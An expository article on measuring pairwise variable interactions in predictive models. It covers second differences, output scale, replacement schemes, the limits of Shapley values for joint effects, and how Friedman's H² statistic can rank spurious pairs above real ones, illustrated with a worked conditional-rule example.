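# Variable-pair importance: explaining non-additive models and testing whether pair scores recover known interactions

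## What it means for two variables to interact

Variable-pair importance is a family of methods for measuring how strongly two inputs of a predictive model act together. A *model* here is a function f that takes the values of several *variables*, such as a driver's age and the car's age, and returns a numerical *prediction*, such as the expected number of insurance claims. Most explanations of models score each variable separately. A *pair score* is a single number for two variables, calculated either for one prediction or for a whole data set. It should be zero when the two variables have no joint effect beyond their separate effects.

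*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea of interaction to the nineteenth-century farming experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in England, which covered every combination of the treatments under study. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs give any information about interactions. An experimenter who changes one variable at a time never sees the effect of changing two together.

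The simplest kind of model to explain is one in which nothing of the sort can happen. An *additive model* has an output that is a sum of functions, each of one variable:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here c is a constant, and each fᵢ is the *main effect* of its variable. Linear regression without product terms is additive, but in other additive models the main effects can curve, jump, or rise and then fall. The general form is called the generalized additive model. Functional ANOVA splits any function into main effects and interactions, and *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the generalized additive model is the special case with only main effects. Each fᵢ can be plotted as a curve, and any prediction is the sum of c and the heights of the curves at the input's values.

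Two variables interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turn this into a condition on the function. If xⱼ and xₖ do not interact, then

f(x) = g(all variables except xⱼ) + h(all variables except xₖ).

Two or more variables *interact* in a function if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those variables. The sum has two terms for a pair and three for a triple. Not interacting with one particular variable is a weaker property than being additive, because a variable may still interact with others. In f = x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃, for instance, x₁ and x₂ do not interact, since the first term leaves out x₂ and the second leaves out x₁, but both interact with x₃.

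### The second difference

Gao and Sun (2026) illustrate the definition in *Beyond Interaction Scores* with two small tables, in which x₁ takes three values and x₂ takes two. The first table is additive, and the second differs from it in one cell.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1, additive | Effect of raising x₂ | x₂ = 1, one cell changed | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 120 | +20 |
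| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 110 | +20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 130 | +60 |

In the additive version, the constant is 100, the main effect of x₁ is 0, −10 or −30 depending on the row, and the main effect of x₂ is 0 or 20. Raising x₂ therefore adds 20 in every row. If the 90 in the bottom row becomes 130, raising x₂ adds 60 in that row and still adds 20 in the others. No constant and main effects can produce the changed table, because the gap between the two columns of an additive table is the same in every row.

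We can measure the departure from additivity by subtracting the effect of x₂ in the first row from its effect in the last: (130 − 70) − (120 − 100) = 40. Without the brackets, this is 130 − 120 − 70 + 100, which is called the *second difference*. It is the output at the point of interest, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 (130), minus the output with only x₁ replaced by 1 (120), minus the output with only x₂ replaced by 0 (70), plus the output with both replaced (100). In the additive table, the same four cells give 90 − 120 − 70 + 100 = 0.

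Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, interpret the second difference geometrically, treating the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. The second difference is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points, and its size measures how far the points are from lying on one plane. It also detects interactions that contain no multiplication. One of their examples is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), an operation common in neural networks that adds two inputs and sets negative totals to zero. If each input is either −1 or 1, the four heights are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the second difference at the highest corner is 2.

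The size and sign of a second difference depend on the values being compared. In the altered table, a comparison within the first two rows gives 120 − 110 − 100 + 90 = 0, even though the two variables interact. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 as the point of interest, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 as the replacements, the result is 70 − 100 − 130 + 120 = −40. Showing that two variables don't interact therefore requires the full set of comparisons. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026) state in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* that a function of two factors is additive if and only if this four-term contrast is zero everywhere. If the function is additive, the terms cancel. To prove the converse, fix the replacement values a₀ and b₀ and suppose that every second difference is zero. Rearranging gives f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + [f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)], which is additive because the first term depends only on a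 and the bracket only on b.

### The scale of the output

Whether two variables interact also depends on the scale of the output. The product x₁·x₂ of two positive variables is an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which is additive. This issue often arises in pharmacology. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter describe the usual standard for two drugs that act independently, which multiplies the fractions that survive each drug. If each drug alone stops half of a yeast culture's growth, the two together should stop three quarters. The second difference in inhibition is then 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.25, but the second difference in the logarithm of the surviving fraction is zero.

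Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. A simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows how easily an analyst can produce one by accident. In the simulated data, log y is the sum of x₁, x₂ and noise, so a regression of y gives a significant product term and a regression of log y does not. Berrington de González and Cox also discuss a lung cancer study in which the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both exposures, against 1 for people with neither. The second difference is +12.2 on the scale of relative risk and about −1.6 after taking logarithms, so the same four numbers give interactions of opposite sign, though the +12.2 could be due to chance. Berrington de González and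 Cox choose the scale according to the purpose of the analysis. A health service deciding whether asbestos workers need a special stop-smoking programme should look at the number of extra cases, and on that scale the effects are roughly additive.

Some interactions survive any rescaling that keeps outputs in the same order. If raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is low and decreases it when x₂ is high, no such rescaling can make the two changes point the same way. Other interactions disappear when the output is rescaled. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, checked 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores in UK Biobank, a British health database. Taking logarithms removed 23.4% of them, and 46.3% disappeared under at least one power transformation. The interaction for height disappeared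 on the log scale, as expected if genes change height by a percentage and men are taller to begin with.

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that interaction is ill-defined without specific modelling assumptions, since a suitable transformation can make any function on a bounded region additive. This goes too far if only order-preserving transformations are allowed, because they cannot remove reversals, where the direction of one variable's effect depends on the value of the other. The argument is still a good reason to state the scale whenever an interaction is reported.

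The choice of scale is easy to overlook with a trained model. Suppose a classifier's log-odds start at −4 and rise by 2 for each of two variables. The classifier is additive in log-odds, but its probabilities are 0.018 with neither variable, 0.119 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, which gives a second difference of 0.28. Gao and Sun measure interactions on scales such as log-odds, whereas Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses predicted probabilities, so their methods could disagree about the same classifier without either being wrong. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a similar result for the Cox model, a standard tool for predicting how long patients survive. The basic model is additive in the logarithm of the momentary risk but has interactions in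 the risk itself and in the probability of survival.

### Removing a variable

In a small table, replacing a value means moving to another row or column. A model with twenty variables needs a value for each one, and most variables have no value that means "absent". An analyst can pick a fixed reference value, but the result then depends on that choice. The usual alternative is to draw replacements from *background data*, a set of rows often sampled from the training data, and average the model's output over the draws.

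Oh's procedure for a pair uses the row x whose prediction needs explaining and a background row z. It computes the prediction for x unchanged, with the value of xᵢ copied from z, with xⱼ copied from z, and with both copied. It combines these four predictions into a second difference, then averages the second differences over n background rows. All other variables keep their values from x. These values are the context of the comparison, and the same pair can have a large second difference in one context and none in another.

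This is *marginal* replacement: the new value comes from the background data without regard to the variables that stay. *Conditional* replacement draws a value consistent with those variables. Oh's version takes it only from the training rows closest to x, as measured on the two variables most correlated with the one being replaced. Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey of one popular way to score single variables, avoids that name because the intervention changes the model's inputs and not anything in the world.

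Both kinds of replacement have drawbacks when variables are correlated. Marginal replacement can give a very heavy person the waist of a thin one, so the model has to predict for a body that does not exist. Conditional replacement avoids most such inputs but can assign importance to variables that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index importance because it is correlated with the variables in the model. Chen and colleagues consider marginal replacement legitimate for questions about the model and conditional replacement legitimate for questions about the process behind the data.

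A formula in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) implies that conditional replacement can find interactions between pairs of variables in purely additive functions. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the variables are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output is 2. With x₂ removed, its expected value given x₁ = 1 is 0.8, so the mean output is 1.8. Removing x₁ instead also gives 1.8, and removing both gives 0. The second difference is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6, even though the function has no interaction. Marginal replacement gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A nonzero conditional score therefore cannot, by itself, show that a model is non-additive. The two kinds of replacement agree when the variables are independent.

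### Which predictions, and which function

A *local* score concerns one prediction and a *global* score the whole data set. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr argue that fields such as personalized medicine need local scores, because a doctor wants to know what drove the prediction for a particular patient. A global score has to summarize many local situations in one number, and a plain average does not work. With independent variables and marginal replacement, the four terms of the second difference all have the same mean over the data, so positive and negative values cancel to exactly zero however strong the interaction is. Global scores avoid this cancellation by averaging squares or absolute values, but they lose the sign.

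A pair score can describe the *generating function*, which is the known formula that produced a synthetic data set, or the model fitted to those data. The two can contain different interactions. Friedman and Popescu point out that when two variables are highly correlated, a learning algorithm can approximate a curved main effect of one by an interaction between them, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Gao and Sun warn that because learning algorithms also fit chance patterns, almost any pair will show at least a slight interaction in a trained model, even when the data were generated without any. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter trained flow-matching models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise, on a simulator of the pulse signal that wearable devices record. The trained models produced interactions even when the simulator's interaction was set to zero. A pair score can thus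 describe a model correctly and still be wrong about the process that generated the data. To separate errors in the score from errors in the model, Oh runs every synthetic test twice, once on the generating function itself and once on models fitted to noisy samples.

### A running example

One of Oh's test functions is a *conditional rule*, a generating function that uses one formula in one region of the input and another formula elsewhere. It has eight variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its output is 4·x₁·x₂ if x₅ exceeds 0.5 and x₁ otherwise. The later sections use a smaller version that one can work through by hand. It has three variables, each an independent fair coin flip with the value 0 or 1:

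f = 4·x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 1, and f = x₁ when x₃ = 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output when x₃ = 0 | Output when x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

When x₃ = 0, the output equals x₁, and x₂ has no effect. When x₃ = 1, the output is 4 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so each affects the output only when the other is 1. The variable x₃ is the *switch variable*. It determines which of the two formulas applies but appears in neither. Because the coin flips are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same results here.

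Written as a single expression, the rule is x₁ − x₁·x₃ + 4·x₁·x₂·x₃. The last term joins all three variables, and an interaction among three variables implies one within each pair. By the formal definition, then, all three pairs interact, although the rule appears to contain only an interaction between x₁ and x₂ in half of the cases. Whoever designs a test must still decide which of the three to count as true pairs.

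## Why one score per variable is not enough

In the most common explanations of a prediction, the scores of the individual variables add up to the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction. These scores are easy to assign when the model is additive. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) compares this case to a company whose total profit is a baseline plus the profits of independent divisions, so each division's contribution is its own profit. When variables interact, their contributions can't be separated this simply.

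In the running example at (1,1,1), meaning x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, the output is 4 and the mean output over all eight inputs is 0.75, so the scores should add up to the difference, 3.25. One procedure starts with no variable known and measures how much the mean output changes when each variable alone becomes known. The changes are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which total only 1.5. Another starts with all three known and measures how much the mean output falls when each variable alone becomes unknown. The falls are 2, 2 and 1.5, which total 5.5. In an additive model, both procedures would give the same scores, with the correct total. Here the first leaves out every joint effect, and the second counts each joint effect once for every variable involved.

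### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* is a compromise between these two extremes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a team among its players. In an explanation of a prediction, the variables take the place of the players. Let v(S) be the mean output when the variables in a set S keep their values from the row in question and all others take values from background data. With p variables, the Shapley value of xᵢ is

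φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with xᵢ added) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out xᵢ, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the variables in S come before xᵢ in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the change in the mean output when xᵢ becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could become known.

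Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, write the formula out for three variables. Of the six possible orders, each variable comes first in two, last in two, and in the middle in two, once after each of the others. The calculation for the running example needs these mean outputs:

| Known variables | Mean output at (1,1,1) | Mean output at (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
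| none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 0.5 |
| all three | 4 | 1 |

At (1,1,1), the score of x₁ is [2·(1.5 − 0.75) + (2.5 − 1.25) + (2 − 1) + 2·(4 − 2)] / 6 = 1.292. The same calculation gives 1.167 for x₂ and 0.792 for x₃. The three scores add up to 3.25, apart from rounding.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms:

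- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all variables known and the mean output with none known.
- *Symmetry*: two variables get equal scores if they always make the same change when added to the same set.
- *Dummy*: a variable that never changes the mean output gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores.

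*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Any list of mean outputs, measured from the starting mean, is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which equals 1 if all members of a particular group are present and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, variables outside the group get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and members get equal shares, by symmetry and efficiency. Additivity then allows each variable's shares to be summed across the weighted games. The proof also shows that the Shapley value divides each pure interaction equally among the variables that take part, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) states.

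If we drop an axiom, other rules become possible. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every set S equally, instead of every order, as the Shapley value does. At (1,1,1) the Banzhaf scores are 1.25, 1.125 and 0.75, which total 3.125 and so violate efficiency. Mase and colleagues find the dummy and symmetry axioms compelling and additivity more debatable. *Feature Importance* (2023) also objects to efficiency, arguing that there is no obvious reason for the importance of variables to add up when they interact.

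In the running example, the variables' individual effects account for 1.5 of the total 3.25, and joint effects account for the other 1.75. More than half of the total is therefore shared credit, but readers can't tell this from the scores 1.292, 1.167 and 0.792. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, warns that people who see only such scores may conclude that the model treats each variable independently.

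### Credit for a variable that the formula ignores

At (1,1,0), the switch variable selects the formula f = x₁, so the output is 1 and changing x₂ would not affect it. The Shapley values are nevertheless 0.708 for x₁, 0.333 for x₂ and −0.792 for x₃.

The score of x₂ comes entirely from orders in which x₂ becomes known before x₃. In two of the six orders, x₂ comes first and raises the mean output from 0.75 to 1.25. In one order, it comes between x₁ and x₃ and raises the mean from 1.5 to 2.5. In the other three, x₃ = 0 is already known and x₂ changes nothing. The average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.333. While the switch variable x₃ is unknown, the formula 4·x₁·x₂ still has a 50% chance of applying, so learning that x₂ = 1 raises the mean output. Learning that x₃ = 0 removes that chance, and the negative score of x₃ includes the resulting drop. The dummy axiom does not apply to x₂,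 because x₂ does affect the output when x₃ = 1.

Changing x₂ to 0 makes the effect more obvious. The output stays the same, but all three scores move:

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 4 | 1.292 | 1.167 | 0.792 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0.708 | 0.333 | −0.792 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 0.542 | −0.333 | 0.042 |

The score of x₂ changes sign although x₂ has no influence in this region, and the switch variable's score goes from strongly negative to almost zero. Someone comparing the explanations in the last two rows would look for a difference in how the model treats them, but the model applies the same formula to both rows and returns the same output.

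In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue from cases like this that Shapley values are inadequate as explanations. In one of their examples, also a conditional rule, the output equals x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees it. They call a variable *irrelevant* to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction, and x₃ is irrelevant here. Yet its Shapley value is 0.125 if all eight inputs are equally likely. They also found relevant variables with a Shapley value of zero, and predictions for which an irrelevant variable outranks a relevant one.

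That conclusion depends on what an explanation is for. By the same definition, x₂ is irrelevant at (1,1,0) in the running example, because x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 guarantee an output of 1. Its score of 0.333 misstates what the formula uses at that input, but correctly measures how much x₂ = 1 raises the expected output, averaged over different states of knowledge about the other variables. An analyst could remove the unwanted credit by drawing background data only from rows with x₃ = 0. The scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ would then be 0.5, 0 and 0, measured from a mean of 0.5. But because x₃, the switch variable, would also get zero, the explanation would no longer show why this formula applies.

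### Exclusive-or

The *exclusive-or* of two variables is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both are fair coin flips, the mean output is 0.5. Learning that x₁ = 1 leaves the mean at 0.5, since x₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true of learning only x₂. Knowing both determines the output. At (1,0) the output is 1, and each variable's Shapley value is 0.25, half of the output's difference from the mean. At (1,1) the output is 0, and each variable's Shapley value is −0.25. The score for x₁ = 1 is therefore positive or negative depending on x₂.

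Giving both variables equal credit is sensible here, and better than testing variables one at a time, which would discard both. But the scores don't show that each variable's effect depends on the other. One of Oh's test functions adds 0.5·x₃ to the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. When the inputs are coin flips, all three variables score exactly 0.25 at (1,0,1), even though x₁ and x₂ affect the output only in combination and x₃ acts on its own.

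*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a non-additive case with d variables in which every variable gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, whatever value the variable takes. One example is a product of independent variables that each average zero. The mean output is zero until every factor is known, so the last factor to become known is credited with the whole output. Shapley values average over all orderings, and each variable is last equally often, so all the variables get equal scores. Exclusive-or is also based on such a product, since it equals (1 − x₁·x₂)/2 when its inputs are coded as −1 and 1.

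### Dividing a joint effect

The axioms imply equal division only after the analyst has decided what to compare the prediction with and what counts as a player. Mase and colleagues use measles to show how much the comparison matters. About 3% of immunized people catch measles if exposed. If 90% of exposed people without immunity catch it, and nobody who is not exposed does, the predicted risk for a person who is exposed and not immune is 0.90. When that person is compared with someone who is neither exposed nor immune, exposure gets all the credit, 0.90, but when the comparison is with someone who is exposed and immune, lack of immunity gets all of it, 0.87. Sarpong and Commey find the same pattern for x₁·x₂ and regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

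Even with the comparison fixed, the joint effect can be divided in different ways. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) gives the example f = x₁·x₂² + x₃, where all three variables go from 0 to 1. Here x₃ contributes 1 on its own. The product x₁·x₂² also contributes 1, but only if x₁ and x₂ both change, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2.

A path-based split increases both variables gradually from 0 to 1 at the same rate. When both equal t, a small increase in x₁ raises the product at a rate of x₂² = t², and a small increase in x₂ raises it at a rate of 2·x₁·x₂ = 2t². Adding up these contributions along the path gives 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. This is the Aumann–Shapley value, called Integrated Gradients in machine learning. Belahcen and Mussard connect it to the ordinary Shapley value by dividing each variable's change into m small steps and treating every step as a player.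 With m = 1 the two variables get equal shares, and with m = 50 x₁ gets 0.333 and x₂ gets 0.667.

Neither the 1/3–2/3 split nor the equal split is determined by the function alone, although Belahcen and Mussard call the first the ground truth and the second biased. The first, path-based split depends on how the data record x₂. If a column contains z = x₂² in place of x₂, the function becomes x₁·z + x₃, and the path-based split becomes 1/2 and 1/2. The equal split avoids this problem because it uses only the start and end values, but it ignores everything the model does between them.

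The choice of split can change practical advice. Belahcen and Mussard compared the equal and path-based splits for 138 loan applicants, each paired with a modified application that the model would approve. The order of the variables differed in 17 cases, or 12.3%. In one case they describe in detail, the applicant's checking account ranked first under both splits. Credit history came second under the equal split, with 0.177 against 0.130 for loans elsewhere, while loans elsewhere came second under the path-based split, with 0.113 against 0.093 for credit history.

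In a heart disease model, even the sign of cholesterol's share depended on how a joint effect was split among three variables. Equal division gave +0.0034, and the path-based split gave −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard consider the positive share an error that could misdirect treatment. However, the whole joint effect was only 0.0103. Their proof that the small-step method approaches the path-based split also covers only smooth functions, and this model consisted of decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds.

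### Early tests of additive explanations

Researchers noticed the problem soon after such explanations became popular. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class it predicted a 96.4% chance of survival. They explained the prediction with Break Down, a method that fixes the variables one after another in a chosen order and records how the mean prediction changes:

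| Order | Sex | Second class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 |

The numbers are percentage points, and both rows add up to the same total. In the first order, travelling in second class lowers the boy's chances, because most second-class passengers were adults. In the second order it raises them a lot, because he is then being compared with children, many of whom were in third class. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the Shapley value is the average of such contributions over all orders. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, gave second class +24 points. That average doesn't show the reversal, which is the best evidence in the example that age and class interact. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore treated age and class as one item, which contributed +53.5 points.

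Gosiewska and Biecek then applied their method to 28 data sets, explaining 50 predictions from each of four models per data set. They report that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to only a little over a third, so 71% is not a safe estimate of how often additive explanations miss something. The tables also show interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations for boosted trees of depth 1, which are supposed to be additive. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data. Another possible cause is the output scale, because such classifiers are normally additive in log-odds, not in probability.

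*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) later tested five additive methods on 2,000 generated formulas with known effects. If a formula contained a joint effect of x₁ and x₂, the test compared that effect with the sum of the two variables' scores, so it accepted any division of the effect between them. SHAP did best, but all five methods got worse with more variables, more interactions and interactions among more variables. Exact Shapley values with marginal replacement should pass this test perfectly, because the axioms make the scores in each separate group of variables add up to the group's effect. SHAP's errors must therefore come largely from estimation, which is a separate problem from the one this section describes. On three real tabular data sets with fitted models of known structure, SHAP's error was close to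 zero.

### What one score can answer

The best defence of the Shapley value is that its sharing rule is explicit. Any method that gives each variable a single score must handle joint effects somehow, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* also points out that most people would choose equal shares if two contributors achieved something that neither could achieve alone. And the scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the mean, with nothing left out or counted twice.

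Mase and colleagues add that there is no true attribution for methods to recover. What happens to the output if x₁ changes is a question about the effect of a cause, and running the model again answers it. Why the output is 4 and not 0.75 is a question about the causes of an effect. Several variables may each have been necessary, and the answer depends on how we define importance. *Feature Importance* asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It means that learning the variable's value raises the expected output by 7.2 units, on average over all orders in which the variables can be learned. This answers the question of how to divide a total among the variables.

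A variable's own score is a poor guide to what would happen if that variable changed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ with independent variables that average zero. At (1,1,1) each variable gets a score of 1, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers it by 2. *Shapley Sets* accepts the equal scores as a division of credit, but proposes giving x₂ and x₃ a single joint score so that readers don't mistake their individual scores for the effect of changing each variable.

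Nor can single scores show whether variables interact. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) says that individual Shapley values make it impossible to assess synergy, where variables achieve more together than separately, or redundancy, where they duplicate each other. A small construction proves the point for the running example. Take the additive function

g = 0.75 + 1.292·(2x₁ − 1) + 1.167·(2x₂ − 1) + 0.792·(2x₃ − 1).

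The mean of g is 0.75. At (1,1,1), its output is 4, apart from rounding, and its Shapley values are 1.292, 1.167 and 0.792, the same as those of the conditional rule. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the output of g by about 2.58 whatever the other variables are. In the conditional rule, the same change lowers the output by 4 at (1,1,1), by 1 at (1,1,0) and not at all at (1,0,1). When the variables are independent coin flips, the same construction works for any set of scores, so single-variable scores for one prediction are always compatible with a model that has no interactions.

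## Pair scores for a whole data set

Single-variable scores cannot provide evidence of an interaction. The second difference provides it for four chosen inputs, and a global pair score extends the idea to the whole data set. The usual approach is to average the model's output over all variables outside the pair, then measure how far the result is from the closest additive function of the pair.

### The partial-dependence surface

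The *partial-dependence surface* of two variables is the mean prediction when an analyst sets both to chosen values and leaves the other variables as they are in the data. Gao and Sun build it as a table. Their grid values are twelve quantiles for a continuous variable and every category, weighted by frequency, for a categorical one. For each combination of grid values, they copy the two values into every row of a sample, run the model on the altered rows and enter the average prediction in the matching cell.

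In the running example, x₃ is 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. Setting x₁ and x₂ to 1 therefore gives outputs of 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. The whole surface has four cells:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Column mean | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The surface still contains the main effects of x₁ and x₂. To remove them, we subtract the row mean and the column mean from each cell. Both include the overall mean, so we add it back once. The bottom right cell becomes 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. The top left cell also becomes 0.5, and the other two become −0.5. In an additive table, all these *residuals* would be zero.

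The *interaction energy*, written Δ, is the mean of the squared residuals, here 0.25. If we draw two values of x₁ and two values of x₂ at random from the grid and compute the second difference of the surface at the four combinations, the mean square over all such draws is always 4Δ. In the running example, both variables change in a quarter of the draws, giving a second difference of 2 or −2. The second difference is zero in the rest, so the mean square is 1.

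The energy is also the mean squared error of the additive table that best fits the surface, so adding any function of a single variable to the model does not change the energy.

Copying two values into every row is marginal replacement, so it can create rows that could not occur. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, points out that this affects the surface only if a variable in the pair both interacts with and is correlated with some variable outside the pair. Friedman also computed a version that takes these correlations into account, which gave nearly identical results on every data set in the paper. That is reassuring, but four or five examples can't establish that the two versions would agree on strongly correlated data.

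### H² and its reversals

The best-known global pair score comes from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. After shifting every partial-dependence function to have mean zero, Friedman and Popescu define

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²,

where the sums cover the rows of the data, Fⱼₖ is the surface for the pair, and Fⱼ and Fₖ are the mean predictions when only one variable is fixed. H² is the share of the surface's variation that the two main effects do not capture. On a grid, it is Δ / (M + Δ), where M is the energy of the main effects: the mean square of the centred row means plus that of the centred column means.

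For x₁ and x₂ in the running example, the row means differ from 0.75 by 0.75 and the column means by 0.5. M is therefore 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125, and H² is 0.25 / 1.0625 = 0.235. The same calculation for the other two pairs gives a surprise:

| Pair | Main-effect energy M | Interaction energy Δ | M/Δ | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.8125 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.235 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.091 |
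| x₂ and x₃ | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.444 |

The pair x₁ and x₂, which the formula multiplies together, has the same energy as the pair x₂ and x₃, where x₃ is the switch variable. H² scores the second pair clearly higher only because x₁ has a larger main effect than x₃.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by Δ gives H² = 1 / (1 + M/Δ). If one pair has more interaction energy than another, H² ranks it lower exactly when its ratio M/Δ is larger. Strong main effects therefore lower the H² of a real interaction.

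Gao and Sun construct an extreme case. Four independent variables take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the generating function is 10·x₁ + x₁·x₂. The fitted model adds only a small error, ε·x₃·x₄. The surface for x₁ and x₂ is 10·x₁ + x₁·x₂, because the error term averages to zero. Its interaction energy is 1, its main-effect energy is 100, and H² is 1/101. The surface for x₃ and x₄ is ε·x₃·x₄. Its energy is only ε², but it has no main effects, so H² is 1, the highest possible value. Making the model more accurate shrinks the energy of this spurious pair toward zero, but its H² stays at 1 however small ε becomes.

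To measure how often such reversals occur, Gao and Sun trained boosted trees on synthetic data with known interactions and made 353,744 comparisons between a true pair and a false pair from the same run. The energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of the comparisons, and H² reversed 7.5% of those correct rankings. In the reversed comparisons, the median M/Δ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false pair.

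False pairs usually far outnumber true ones, so even a reversal rate of 7.5% can put many false pairs at the top of a list. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten were pairs of irrelevant variables whose energies were four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

Friedman and Popescu partly anticipated the problem. They warn that H² does not show how much an interaction matters to the model as a whole, and they recommend checking only important variables. This screening would probably have removed most of the false pairs in Gao and Sun's runs, since 88% of those in the top 15 by H² joined two irrelevant variables. But it would not correct the low score of a strong interaction between variables with large main effects.

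For analysts who want only the influential interactions, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* suggests replacing the denominator with the variation of the whole model. Friedman later adopted a score of this kind, the square root of the ratio of Δ to the function's variance. In the running example the variance is 1.6875, so the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃) each score 0.385 and (x₁, x₃) scores 0.192. Every pair has the same divisor, so this score ranks pairs in the same order as energy does.

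Gao and Sun prove that this ranking places all interacting pairs above all others if the root-mean-square error of every estimated surface is less than half the square root of the smallest energy among the interacting pairs of the generating function. The proof uses the fact that removing main effects never enlarges an error, so a pair with an additive surface stays below this threshold and an interacting pair stays above it. H² has no comparable guarantee, because it depends only on shape, and a tiny error can have any shape.

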